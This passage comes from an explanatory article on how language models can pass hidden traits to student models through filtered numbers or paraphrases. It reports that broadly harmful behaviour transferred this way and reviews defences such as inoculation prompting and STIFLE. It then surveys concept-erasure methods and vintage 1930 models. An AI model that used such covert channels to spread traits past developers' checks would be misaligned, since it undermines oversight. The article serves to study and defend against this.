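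The theorem assumes identical starting parameters, a small change in the teacher, and a single small step of plain gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs. Real finetuning takes hundreds of steps on sampled text. A student that moves towards the teacher also may not acquire all of its traits. If the owl score in the example were a − 2b, the teacher's score would rise by 1 and the student's would fall by 0.1. But if the teacher's change was a gradient step that directly raised the owl score, then to a first approximation the student's score cannot fall.

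The experiment with the cat-loving teacher does not quite fit the theorem either. That teacher has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its instruction, so Δ_T is zero. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that were finetuned to have their preference, which is the case the theorem describes.

### Paraphrases and neighbouring traits

Numbers make up little of what developers train on, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the team kept only those above 0.95. They finetuned students on 10,000 of the paraphrases and compared these students with others whose teacher had no favourite animal. The first group's preference was 19.1 percentage points higher for dolphins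 and 11.1 points higher for eagles. It was 2 to 3 points higher for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance.

They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insult dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The students still preferred dolphins by an extra 18.1 points. With eagles and insults to eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. In the knee injection case, a model that favours the injection might paraphrase the reports of the failed trials accurately and still make another copy of itself more favourable to the injection.

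A second model checked a sample of the paraphrases, and the team read the ones it flagged. They found only nine in which the teacher had softened or reversed an insult, but they did no wider human check of how faithful the paraphrases were. Training on paraphrased insults also evidently did little to turn students against dolphins. When a neutral teacher wrote the paraphrases, its students liked dolphins about as much as the untrained model did (34.4 per cent compared with 31.8). Text that does change a student's opinion might therefore still block the transfer.

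A student can also acquire a trait that resembles the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers 30 different favourite colours and measured how much the probability of every colour changed in each student. They used the average of

ln( probability after training / probability before ).

If "emerald" rose from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and "green" from 5 to 20 per cent, green would have the larger gain in log probability, 1.39 against 1.10. Green did gain more than emerald with an emerald-loving teacher. Across colours, animals and cities, in several models and kinds of training data, another trait gained more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 cases. In 508 of those, at least one such trait belonged to the same group as the teacher's, such as a similar hue or a city in the same region.

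A developer who knows about one bias in a teacher and tests students only for that bias could therefore miss a related one. Checking only a student's most common answer could also miss changes in the probabilities of its answers. Nief and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Zhao and Zhong found the same clusters of related traits in that model as in others.

### Low-rank finetuning

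Most of these experiments with open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to finetune. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of parameters, the finetuned table is

W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where B and A are long, thin tables, the rank r is their narrow dimension, and α sets the size of the correction. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. At rank 8, B and A together have only 64,000.

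Nief and colleagues varied the rank while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the animal, for Qwen2.5-7B with its default system prompt:

| Teacher's animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
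| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

Each preference was strongest at some intermediate rank and had mostly disappeared by rank 512. It also disappeared when the team finetuned all the parameters. One explanation is that a student with enough adjustable parameters can learn the patterns in the teacher's numbers directly, while a more constrained student may reproduce them more easily by shifting somewhat toward a preference for cats.

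The preference also depended on the system prompt. A rank-32 student of the teacher with the wolf preference named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with an empty prompt. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the training prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context.

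### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues explain how meaningless numbers could transmit a preference. They calculated the average difference between the teacher's internal vectors with the cat instruction and with a neutral one. When they added this difference, called a steering vector, to a model with no instruction, the model wrote numbers that gave students the preference. When they removed it from the instructed teacher, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. The students' internal vectors had shifted in a direction similar to the steering vector, and reversing the shift removed more than half of the preference.

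On this account, the steering vector makes the model more likely to mention cats and also affects which digits it chooses. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the effect on the digits. A student model that learns to reproduce this effect acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats. The effect on the digits differs from model to model, which would explain why a different model usually doesn't acquire the preference from the same numbers.

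The account also predicts which preferences will pass to students. Across 16 animals, a student was more likely to acquire the preference if the steering vector could make an untrained model express it (rank correlation 0.75). The vector never had this effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not acquire those preferences. When a teacher had a random steering vector, its students learned that vector too, although it had no recognisable meaning.

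Nief and colleagues (in Qwen models) and Blank and colleagues (in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models) both found that subliminal preferences for animals disappear with full finetuning. But Blank and colleagues also used steering vectors to create teachers with more noticeable traits, such as talking like a pirate. Some of these traits passed through numbers to fully finetuned students, though less often than with LoRA, so their results don't support the claim that traits transfer only with low-rank training.

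The two groups disagree about whether transfer depends on the training algorithm. Blank and colleagues found that the preference passed on only with algorithms that adjust the step size separately for each parameter, such as Adam. Nief and colleagues found plain gradient descent about equally effective. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, agree with Nief and colleagues but add that plain gradient descent needs a much higher learning rate. They also obtained transfer with full finetuning and plain gradient descent in the small base model Pythia-160M. The effect therefore doesn't strictly require LoRA, although LoRA may be why it is large in the bigger chat models. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's finetuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

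### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need a common origin. They trained thousands of students on filtered numbers, using many settings, and counted how many assigned the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
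| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Far more students beat the controls than chance would produce, even between Pythia and OLMo. But the rises were small, and the medians include only students that beat the controls. Sharing the initial parameters helped a great deal in Pythia but gave no clear advantage among OLMo models, so the theorem describes a sufficient but not necessary condition for transfer.

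Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. In another test, the team replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random, preserving only these frequencies. This destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers, yet 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A student from another family could conceivably learn something from such frequencies if both models associate the same numbers with the same animal.

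### What each countermeasure needs to know

A developer who knows the teacher's base model can choose a student with a different one. This was enough to prevent transfer in the chat models that Blank and colleagues tested. It is less reliable for ordinary prose, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Prose can retain faint associations with a trait even after a filter removes every direct mention.

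To make this choice, the developer needs records of which model produced each piece of text, and text from the web usually has none. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping such records and testing the teacher for unwanted traits, but they tried neither. Testing the teacher may give a poor estimate of what it will pass on. When Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents praising bears, moving the praise from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference for bears about as strong but substantially reduced its transfer.

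Other defences require developers to know the trait. In inoculation prompting, they put the instruction that causes the trait, such as "You love owls", in front of the student's training examples. If the teacher's preference came from the same instruction, the student already behaves as the teacher did, so it has almost nothing new to learn from the numbers. Developers remove the instruction when they use the model. This doesn't work for a prejudice nobody has noticed, because nobody can write the instruction for it.

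Data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributes to a behaviour, also needs a behaviour to measure. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that it could not do so reliably. The methods tested usually identified the most influential tokens, but training on the tokens they ranked least influential sometimes produced as much subliminal learning as training on a random selection.

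Restricting how far the student moves in any direction may help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* describes a penalty, strongest early in training, for departing from the starting model's predictions. In models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the penalty substantially reduced the transfer while preserving much of the improvement on the intended task, and it was more consistent than paraphrasing the data. The developer doesn't need to know what the trait is, but the penalty also keeps the student close to whatever biases it already had.

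Egan and colleagues instead try to identify the unknown trait. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks, all from the same teacher. Developers finetune the same base model separately on each dataset and record how its parameters change. A trait that the teacher expresses on every task should change the parameters by a similar amount each time, whereas the changes caused by learning skills should vary with the task.

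Suppose three datasets move the student by 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2 in the direction of a trait, and by 8, 2 and 5 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. STIFLE divides each average by its variance, which is 0.02 for the trait and 6 for the skill. The results are 50 and about 0.8, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait. With more directions, the method multiplies the average change by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Developers can then exaggerate the estimated direction until the model brings up the trait in unrelated conversations, which lets them identify the trait, and then subtract that direction from the model.

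In tests on animal preferences, Egan and colleagues recovered the traits without labels and suppressed them with almost no loss of ability. However, the method always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no trait. It can also fail if the trait is useful for the tasks or appears only in some of the datasets. For example, a bias about women's pain might be prominent in medical answers but nearly absent from code.

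### From animals to human biases

A preference for an animal is convenient to study because experimenters can give it to the teacher and know that the student doesn't yet have it to the same degree. But a teacher and student from the same base model both already have the human biases it learned in pretraining, such as the textbooks' opinion of the injection. That opinion is not part of the teacher's change Δ_T, so the theorem predicts no further push towards it. STIFLE would not find it either, because it examines only what finetuning changed.

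Subliminal learning could transmit such a bias when the teacher has it and the student does not. The teacher might have acquired it from human raters after pretraining. Or a developer might have removed it from the student, then finetuned the student on harmless-looking text generated by an uncorrected copy. The two models would then differ partly in that bias, so training the student to match the copy's outputs could bring some of it back. None of the experiments above tested this directly.

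Some studies have tested traits other than preferences for animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words, filtered out anything about counting or spelling from its answers to general requests, and found that a student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. Cloud and colleagues found that broadly harmful behaviour could pass through numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the transfer of preferences for five attributes of human faces, which is closer to prejudice. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) extended the tests to actors and politicians.

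A preference for a politician is simpler than many human biases, because a model can express it by naming one person more often. A model that discounts pain only when the patient is a woman must respond differently depending on context. Blank and colleagues found that instructions did not pass to student models when a single steering vector approximated them poorly. If a conditional prejudice is hard to represent as one vector, it might pass less easily than a love of owls. A general tendency to distrust women would be simpler and might pass more easily.

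## Attempts to erase information from learned representations

A developer who finds an inherited bias in a trained model can try to delete the information behind it. If the hospital's system discounts women's reports of pain, the engineers might start by removing the patient's sex from every record. But the records still list medicines, height and past pregnancies, and a network can infer the patient's sex from these.

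Stand-ins are even harder to avoid in ordinary text. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks on Twitter messages to predict either whether a message had originally contained positive or negative emojis, or whether it had mentioned another user. The networks received only the text, and the researchers balanced the data so that knowing a writer's race, gender or age did not help with the task. They then trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict these attributes from the networks' internal vectors. Random guessing would be right half the time, but the attacker identified the writer's race from the emoji network's vectors 64.5 per cent of the time. The race labels were themselves estimates, based on dialect and location. When the researchers unbalanced the data so that race did help to predict the emojis, the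 attacker's accuracy rose to 73.5 per cent.

### An adversary that only seemed to fail

Elazar and Goldberg tried to remove this information with adversarial training, in which the network learns to defeat an adversary that looks for the attribute in its vectors. The adversary minimises its own penalty, and the network minimises

task penalty − λ × adversary's penalty,

where λ sets how much hiding the attribute matters compared with the task.

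The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50 per cent and stayed there. For race in the emoji network it was 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data, which looks like complete removal. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new attacker, with the same design as the adversary and on the same data. It reached 56.0 per cent. The other settings had the same problem:

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
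|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

A likely reason is that the adversary learns from a network that is being updated to defeat it, while the attacker learns from a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the messages attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words. A word that only one group uses may appear so seldom that training barely adjusts its vector.

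Stronger adversaries helped in some settings. With five adversaries at once, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from the emoji network fell to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could not learn its task at all. An accuracy of 54.8 per cent is a small leak, but a better attacker might find more.

### Word vectors without a gender direction

Other researchers had meanwhile tried to remove gender from word embeddings, which pick up associations from the words that people write near each other. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along the direction from "she" to "he". Their method sets this component to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "king". GN-GloVe, a 2018 method, instead trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can discard.

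In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) pointed out that both methods leave most distances between words unchanged. In a simplified embedding with two coordinates, the first of which is gender, "nurse" might be (−3, 4), "receptionist" (−2, 4) and "captain" (3, −4). Setting the first coordinate to zero makes all three neutral by the 2016 measure. But "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "captain", so anyone who knows the stereotype about receptionists can work out the one about nurses.

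To measure how much gender remained, they took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and had an algorithm sort them into two groups without labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. For each profession, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were male-biased words and compared the count with the profession's original bias.

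| Measure | 2016 method, before → after | GN-GloVe, ordinary → gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Groups match original gender bias | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

The first row probably overstates how much prejudice survived. The words that the 2016 method ranked as most female-biased included "breastfeeding", "bra" and "mums", and an embedding with no trace of gender in these words would have lost part of their meaning. The result for professions is more worrying, because "nurse" and "captain" do not have a gender by definition. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that sorts job applications, which can learn from past decisions to favour typically male words even if those words no longer point towards "he".

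### Linear erasure

One response was to learn which directions to delete rather than choose one in advance. Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and others introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe to predict the concept, then deletes from every vector the direction that the probe uses. What remains lies in the probe's nullspace, the set of directions that don't affect its predictions. A second probe may still be able to predict the concept from another direction, so the method deletes that one too, and repeats until new probes do no better than guessing. Each round also deletes anything else that the network encoded along the same direction.

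*LEACE* (2023) replaced this trial and error with a formula. The name stands for "least-squares concept erasure". Let x be a vector and let z be the concept, with 1 for women and 0 for men. The covariance between z and the i-th number in the vector is

Cov(xᵢ, z) = P(z = 1) × (average xᵢ for women − average xᵢ for everyone).

All these covariances are zero exactly when women and men have the same average vector. The paper proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the vectors to be linearly guarded, meaning that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected penalty than a constant guess. A linear probe's average output for women depends only on the women's average vector, and the same is true for men. The usual penalties are convex, so variation around a group's average output can't lower the expected penalty. If both groups have the same average vector, giving everyone the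 probe's average output would therefore do at least as well as using the probe.

The eraser that meets this condition with the smallest average change to the vectors is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

The eraser subtracts the part after the minus sign. In that part, μ is the average vector, and W is a "whitening" step that rescales the data to vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that lies along directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

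Suppose a network represents each patient with two uncorrelated numbers whose variances are 4 and 1. Half the patients are women, and their averages are higher than the men's by 2 and 1. One patient is 4 above the overall average on the first number and exactly average on the second, so x − μ is (4, 0). Whitening divides the first number by its standard deviation of 2, which turns (4, 0) into (2, 0) and the difference between women and men from (2, 1) into (1, 1). The part of (2, 0) that lies along (1, 1) is (1, 1), and undoing the whitening turns this into (2, 1). The eraser subtracts this from (4, 0), leaving (2, −1).

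The simpler method of deleting everything along the original direction (2, 1) would also equalise the averages, but it would change the vectors by an average squared distance of 3.4, compared with 2.5 for LEACE.

*LEACE* erases a concept from a whole language model by applying the formula at each layer in turn. The guarantee holds for the data used to calculate the averages and covariances. The averages may differ slightly for new patients, so a linear probe may do a little better than guessing.

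### A concept that linear probes miss

Suppose that the two numbers are a patient's own pain rating and the doctor's rating of the same pain, each either high (1) or low (−1). In this invented hospital, doctors always agree with men and always contradict women. If high and low ratings are equally common, the patients look like this:

| Patient's rating | Doctor's rating | Sex | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
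| 1 | 1 | Man | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Man | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Woman | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Woman | −1 |

Men and women both average (0, 0), so the covariance with sex is zero. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives everybody a 50 per cent chance of being a woman. But multiplying the two numbers identifies the patient's sex every time, and a neural network can learn to compute such a product in its later layers.

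A linear rule can still do better than chance under linear guardedness. The rule "a man if the two numbers add up to more than 1, otherwise a woman" is right about three of the four patients. The guarantee concerns the expected penalty rather than accuracy, and a rule that is confidently wrong about the fourth patient incurs a large penalty.

Real vectors also contain much information that linear probes miss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to vectors that four vision models produced for CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling". They scored attackers by AUROC, the probability that a random face with the attribute gets a higher score than a random face without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. Across 85 pairs of attributes, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires.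 On new faces, linear attackers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the vision model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

A linear model that uses the erased vectors for another task can also reveal the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that this cannot happen if the model chooses between only two answers, but the proof assumes a stricter form of guardedness than LEACE provides. Under that form, a classifier that reports only two fixed levels of confidence must not be able to predict the concept better than chance. The four patients above do not meet this requirement, because the rule described there is right three times in four.

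Even a linear classifier can leak the concept if it has more than two possible answers. Ravfogel and colleagues use an arrangement like the table of pain ratings, and a classifier with four possible answers, one for each corner. To score a corner, the classifier multiplies each of the patient's coordinates by the corner's matching coordinate, adds the products and multiplies the sum by a positive constant, α. For a patient at (1, 1) and α = 3, the correct corner scores 6, its two neighbours score 0 and the opposite corner scores −6. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives the correct corner a probability of about 99.5 per cent. Anyone who learns which corner the classifier chose also learns the patient's sex.

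A triage program that sorts patients into four categories could leak their sex in this way. The argument also applies to language models, whose last step is a softmax over tens of thousands of tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the softmax is not linear. Researchers had assumed that this step was linear and therefore could not recover an erased concept.

### Erasure against nonlinear probes

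To protect against every possible probe, the vectors must be statistically independent of the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Roughly, HSIC is the sum of the squared correlations between functions of the vector and functions of the concept. In the pain ratings example, the product of the two numbers is a function of the vector that correlates with the concept. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the concept are independent.

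The Obliviator method trains a series of small networks that transform the vectors step by step. Each network lowers the vectors' HSIC with the unwanted concept while keeping their HSIC high with the original vectors and, if labels are available, with the task. Between steps, the method rearranges the vectors to make task information easier to preserve.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on vectors from the language model BERT. In the dataset Bias in Bios, the task is to identify which of 28 professions a short biography describes, and the concept to erase is gender. Two other datasets resemble the emoji and mention tasks of 2018, with race as the concept. The researchers used several nonlinear probes to measure how much of the concept remained, and reported the result from the most accurate one. When BERT had received extra training on the task, the best earlier method left the concept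 12 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Obliviator brought it close to chance in all three datasets. It reduced accuracy only slightly on the emoji and mention tasks when it had the task labels, but it made professions noticeably harder to identify.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found a cheaper way. An encoder e turns the original vector x into an erased vector z, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from z and the concept c. Training minimises

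‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c).

The decoder receives the patient's or writer's gender separately, so z must contain everything needed to rebuild x except gender. The method therefore preserves useful information even when the task is not known in advance. The table compares it with Obliviator on Bias in Bios, when gender can still be predicted with about the same accuracy under both methods. The range for Obliviator covers the versions with and without task labels.

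| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

This is a large improvement, although the method's developers made the comparison themselves, and gender was still somewhat predictable from the Llama vectors. Simai and colleagues also prove that their method removes the concept completely and keeps everything else, but only if reconstruction is perfect and z is exactly independent of c across the whole population. Training on a finite sample guarantees neither. Experiments can show only that particular probes failed to recover the concept, and in 2018 a new classifier recovered considerable information after an adversary had failed.

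The claim that erasing a concept keeps everything else also assumes that everything else is independent of that concept. In biographies, profession is not independent of gender, because some professions employ far more women than others. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases a method cannot completely erase the concept and also completely preserve everything else.

### The cost when the concept is correlated with the task

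The conflict is severe when the information to be erased is an opinion that is often right. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 treatments work, and doctors judge 80 of the 100 correctly, with ten errors in each direction. They endorse 50 treatments, of which 40 work, and reject 50, of which 10 work. If an eraser makes a system's vectors completely independent of the doctors' opinion, the system must predict "works" equally often for endorsed and rejected treatments.

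If the system labels q treatments in each group as effective, it makes at least |40 − q| errors among the endorsed treatments, of which 40 work, and at least |q − 10| among the rejected ones, of which 10 work. These add up to at least 30 errors, so the system can be right about at most 70 treatments, whereas copying the doctors would get 80 right. A system that had read every trial and got all 100 right would fail the test of independence, because whether a treatment works is correlated with whether doctors endorse it.

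No eraser can avoid this part of the loss of accuracy, but another part depends on how a particular network arranges its information. On the same biographies, Obliviator lost less accuracy in predicting professions with vectors from Llama and DeepSeek than with those from BERT. With task labels, it could erase gender from DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects what a model has learned, not just the world itself. The loss also depends on the data used to fit the eraser. It grew when they gave one dialect a larger share of the happy messages and a smaller share of the sad ones.

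Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to reduce avoidable interference by separating the concept from the task before erasing it. They measure interference as the proportion by which erasing one concept lowers a probe's score for another. If erasing sex lowers the score for a diagnosis from 0.5 to 0.2, the interference is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. Lowering the interference before erasure improved accuracy for the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, and about as much of the concept remained as with erasure alone.

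### Leakage within task classes

Erasure can lose useful information and still fail to protect anyone. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat the condition. The lung is collapsed in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube, and no eraser can prevent that. The hospital can only hope to hide any further information about the tube.

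LEACE tries to hide the whole association, which has an odd effect. Suppose a linear program gives each image a score of 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 for a healthy one. The scores average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, which one can achieve by lowering every score for patients with a tube by 0.77:

| | Tube | No tube |
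|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.23 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.77 | 0 |

Anybody who knows the diagnosis can now tell from the score whether the patient has a tube, which was not possible before. A treated patient with a collapsed lung (0.23) is also harder to distinguish from a healthy person (0). He and colleagues prove that if the task and the attribute are associated, and the erased vectors still have different averages for the two diagnoses, the vectors must leak the attribute within at least one diagnosis.

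Their solution, TC-LEACE (the letters stand for "task-conditional"), removes only the differences between patients who have the same diagnosis. It leaves alone the association that the diagnosis would reveal anyway. On vectors from a medical vision model, the AUROC scores were:

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
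| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE removed much of the linear probe's ability to detect a collapsed lung. TC-LEACE restored most of what was lost without leaking more information about tubes, but a neural network could still detect tubes after either method was applied.

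Two common checks would have missed the leak after LEACE. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. An attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the vectors appeared to add nothing. Another eraser, which its developers had proposed for medical images, made the leak worse. A neural network that knew the diagnosis scored 0.066 to 0.142 higher at detecting tubes with the erased vectors than with the original ones.

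The evidence for TC-LEACE is limited to strong associations. Only about 170 of the X-rays had a tube without a collapsed lung. For the faces in CelebA, where most attributes are weakly related, the improvement in task accuracy was small and did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues chose in advance.

### Could "human-derived" be a concept to erase?

He and colleagues note that fitting any eraser requires labels for the attribute, and the proofs in *LEACE* assume that every class of the concept occurs in the data. Engineers therefore can't erase a bias until somebody has noticed it and labelled enough examples of the relevant attribute, such as a patient's sex or a trial's funding.

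If the label to be erased were "human-derived," every example would be in the same class, because every vector in a language model trained on human text depends on human input. The covariance between the vectors and a constant label is zero, so LEACE would return every vector unchanged. An adversary trained to detect a model's knowledge of people has the same problem.

One might create a second class by labelling texts as written by a person or by a model. But models learn from people, so a probe would mostly pick up differences in style. The knee injection could be equally popular in both classes, and erasing the difference between them would leave the error in place. Vectors from a network trained by self-play would be a better example of representations learned without human data. However, AlphaZero learned the value of a queen without seeing a human game, so removing every concept that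 people also have would remove much of what makes a network good at its task. A probe could also tell two separately trained networks apart by accidental differences in how they arrange their vectors.

People can supply a narrower label, such as "doctors endorse this treatment". Erasing it completely would limit the system to 70 correct verdicts out of 100. TC-LEACE suggests a more promising target, removing the doctors' opinion only among treatments with the same true effect. This target resembles the measure of copying that holds the truth fixed, and a system that got every treatment right would meet it.

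Engineers need to know the truth about some treatments to fit such an eraser, but not to use it, because TC-LEACE applies the same transformation to every new vector. They could fit it on treatments that large trials have settled and then apply it to unsettled ones. The guarantee would not extend to the unsettled treatments, and it would cover only linear probes. None of these experiments tested whether an eraser fitted on known human errors also removes unknown ones. Engineers could check this by leaving some known errors out of the fitting data. They would also need to be right about which treatments are settled. If they list the knee injection as effective because the failed trials were never published, they will fit the eraser with the doctors' mistake labeled as truth.

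## Attempts to keep information out of the training data

A developer can leave information out of the training text and train a new model, instead of erasing the information from a finished network. This takes far more computation than fitting an eraser, and it is often hard to tell whether it worked. Suppose the hospital's engineers remove every document that praises the knee injection, and the new model recommends the injection anyway. They may have missed a document, or something else in the training data may have led to the same recommendation.

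Checking whether information was kept out of the training data is easier when the information can be dated. A historical language model, also called a vintage model, learns only from text written before a chosen day. Nobody in 1930 knew who would be president of the United States in 1936, so if a model with a 1930 cutoff reliably names that president, later text has leaked into its training data.

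### Talkie, a model from 1930

Talkie, released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call it the largest vintage model they are aware of. They made it in six steps:

1. They collected books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.
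2. They built an anachronism classifier, which judges each document by its n-grams (short runs of words), and filtered the collection with it.
3. They trained the base model on what remained.
4. They turned old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books into pairs of requests and responses, and finetuned the model on these.
5. They generated new requests, such as summarising a document, and trained talkie towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred.
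6. They finetuned it again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

The classifier missed some later text. When the team asked who was president in 1936 and what he had signed, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his New Deal laws, but got the years of two wrong. Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, although their caption for the exchange names the 13-billion-parameter version. That larger version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

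A single phrase doesn't reliably show a document's age. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in 1914, so a filter that rejected every document containing a modern-sounding phrase would also remove genuine old text. At this scale, even a very good filter lets through a lot of modern text. If one token in 10,000 came from after 1930, talkie would have trained on 26 million modern tokens, or 260 books of 100,000 tokens each.

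Asking a model for predictions is a poor test for leakage. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* (2026) shows an exchange in which talkie predicts that no second world war is coming, because the madness of 1914–1918 has passed. A reader who saw only that answer would conclude that the corpus was clean.

### The modern twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Talkie did worse than its twin on average in standard tests. Leaving out questions about things that did not exist in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The team suspects that much of the remaining gap comes from badly transcribed text and a different mix of subjects.

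The pair of models comes close to the pretraining experiment on biases that Itzhak and colleagues rejected as too expensive. But Levine and colleagues have reported comparing only the models' abilities, not their biases.

### How later information gets in

Some later text enters a corpus of old texts through libraries and publishers. A catalogue may give the wrong year for a book, or a book from 1925 may include a preface written for a 1960 edition. Editors also add footnotes and introductions to historical documents long after the documents were written.

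Modern information can also enter through transcription. Every text in talkie's corpus began on paper, so a program had to convert the scanned pages into characters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). Older OCR programs make many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on their output was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Modern AI systems transcribe more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, presumably because they fill in unclear passages with the text they predict is most likely. The team is developing its own "vintage" OCR system to avoid both problems.

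Modern influence also came in through the AI judge. Training with Claude's ratings raised talkie's average instruction-following score from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, and left the 7-billion-parameter version writing in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Filtering the old books could not have prevented this, because the habit came from the ratings. Levine and colleagues hope that vintage models can eventually serve as the judges.

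### A model from 1913

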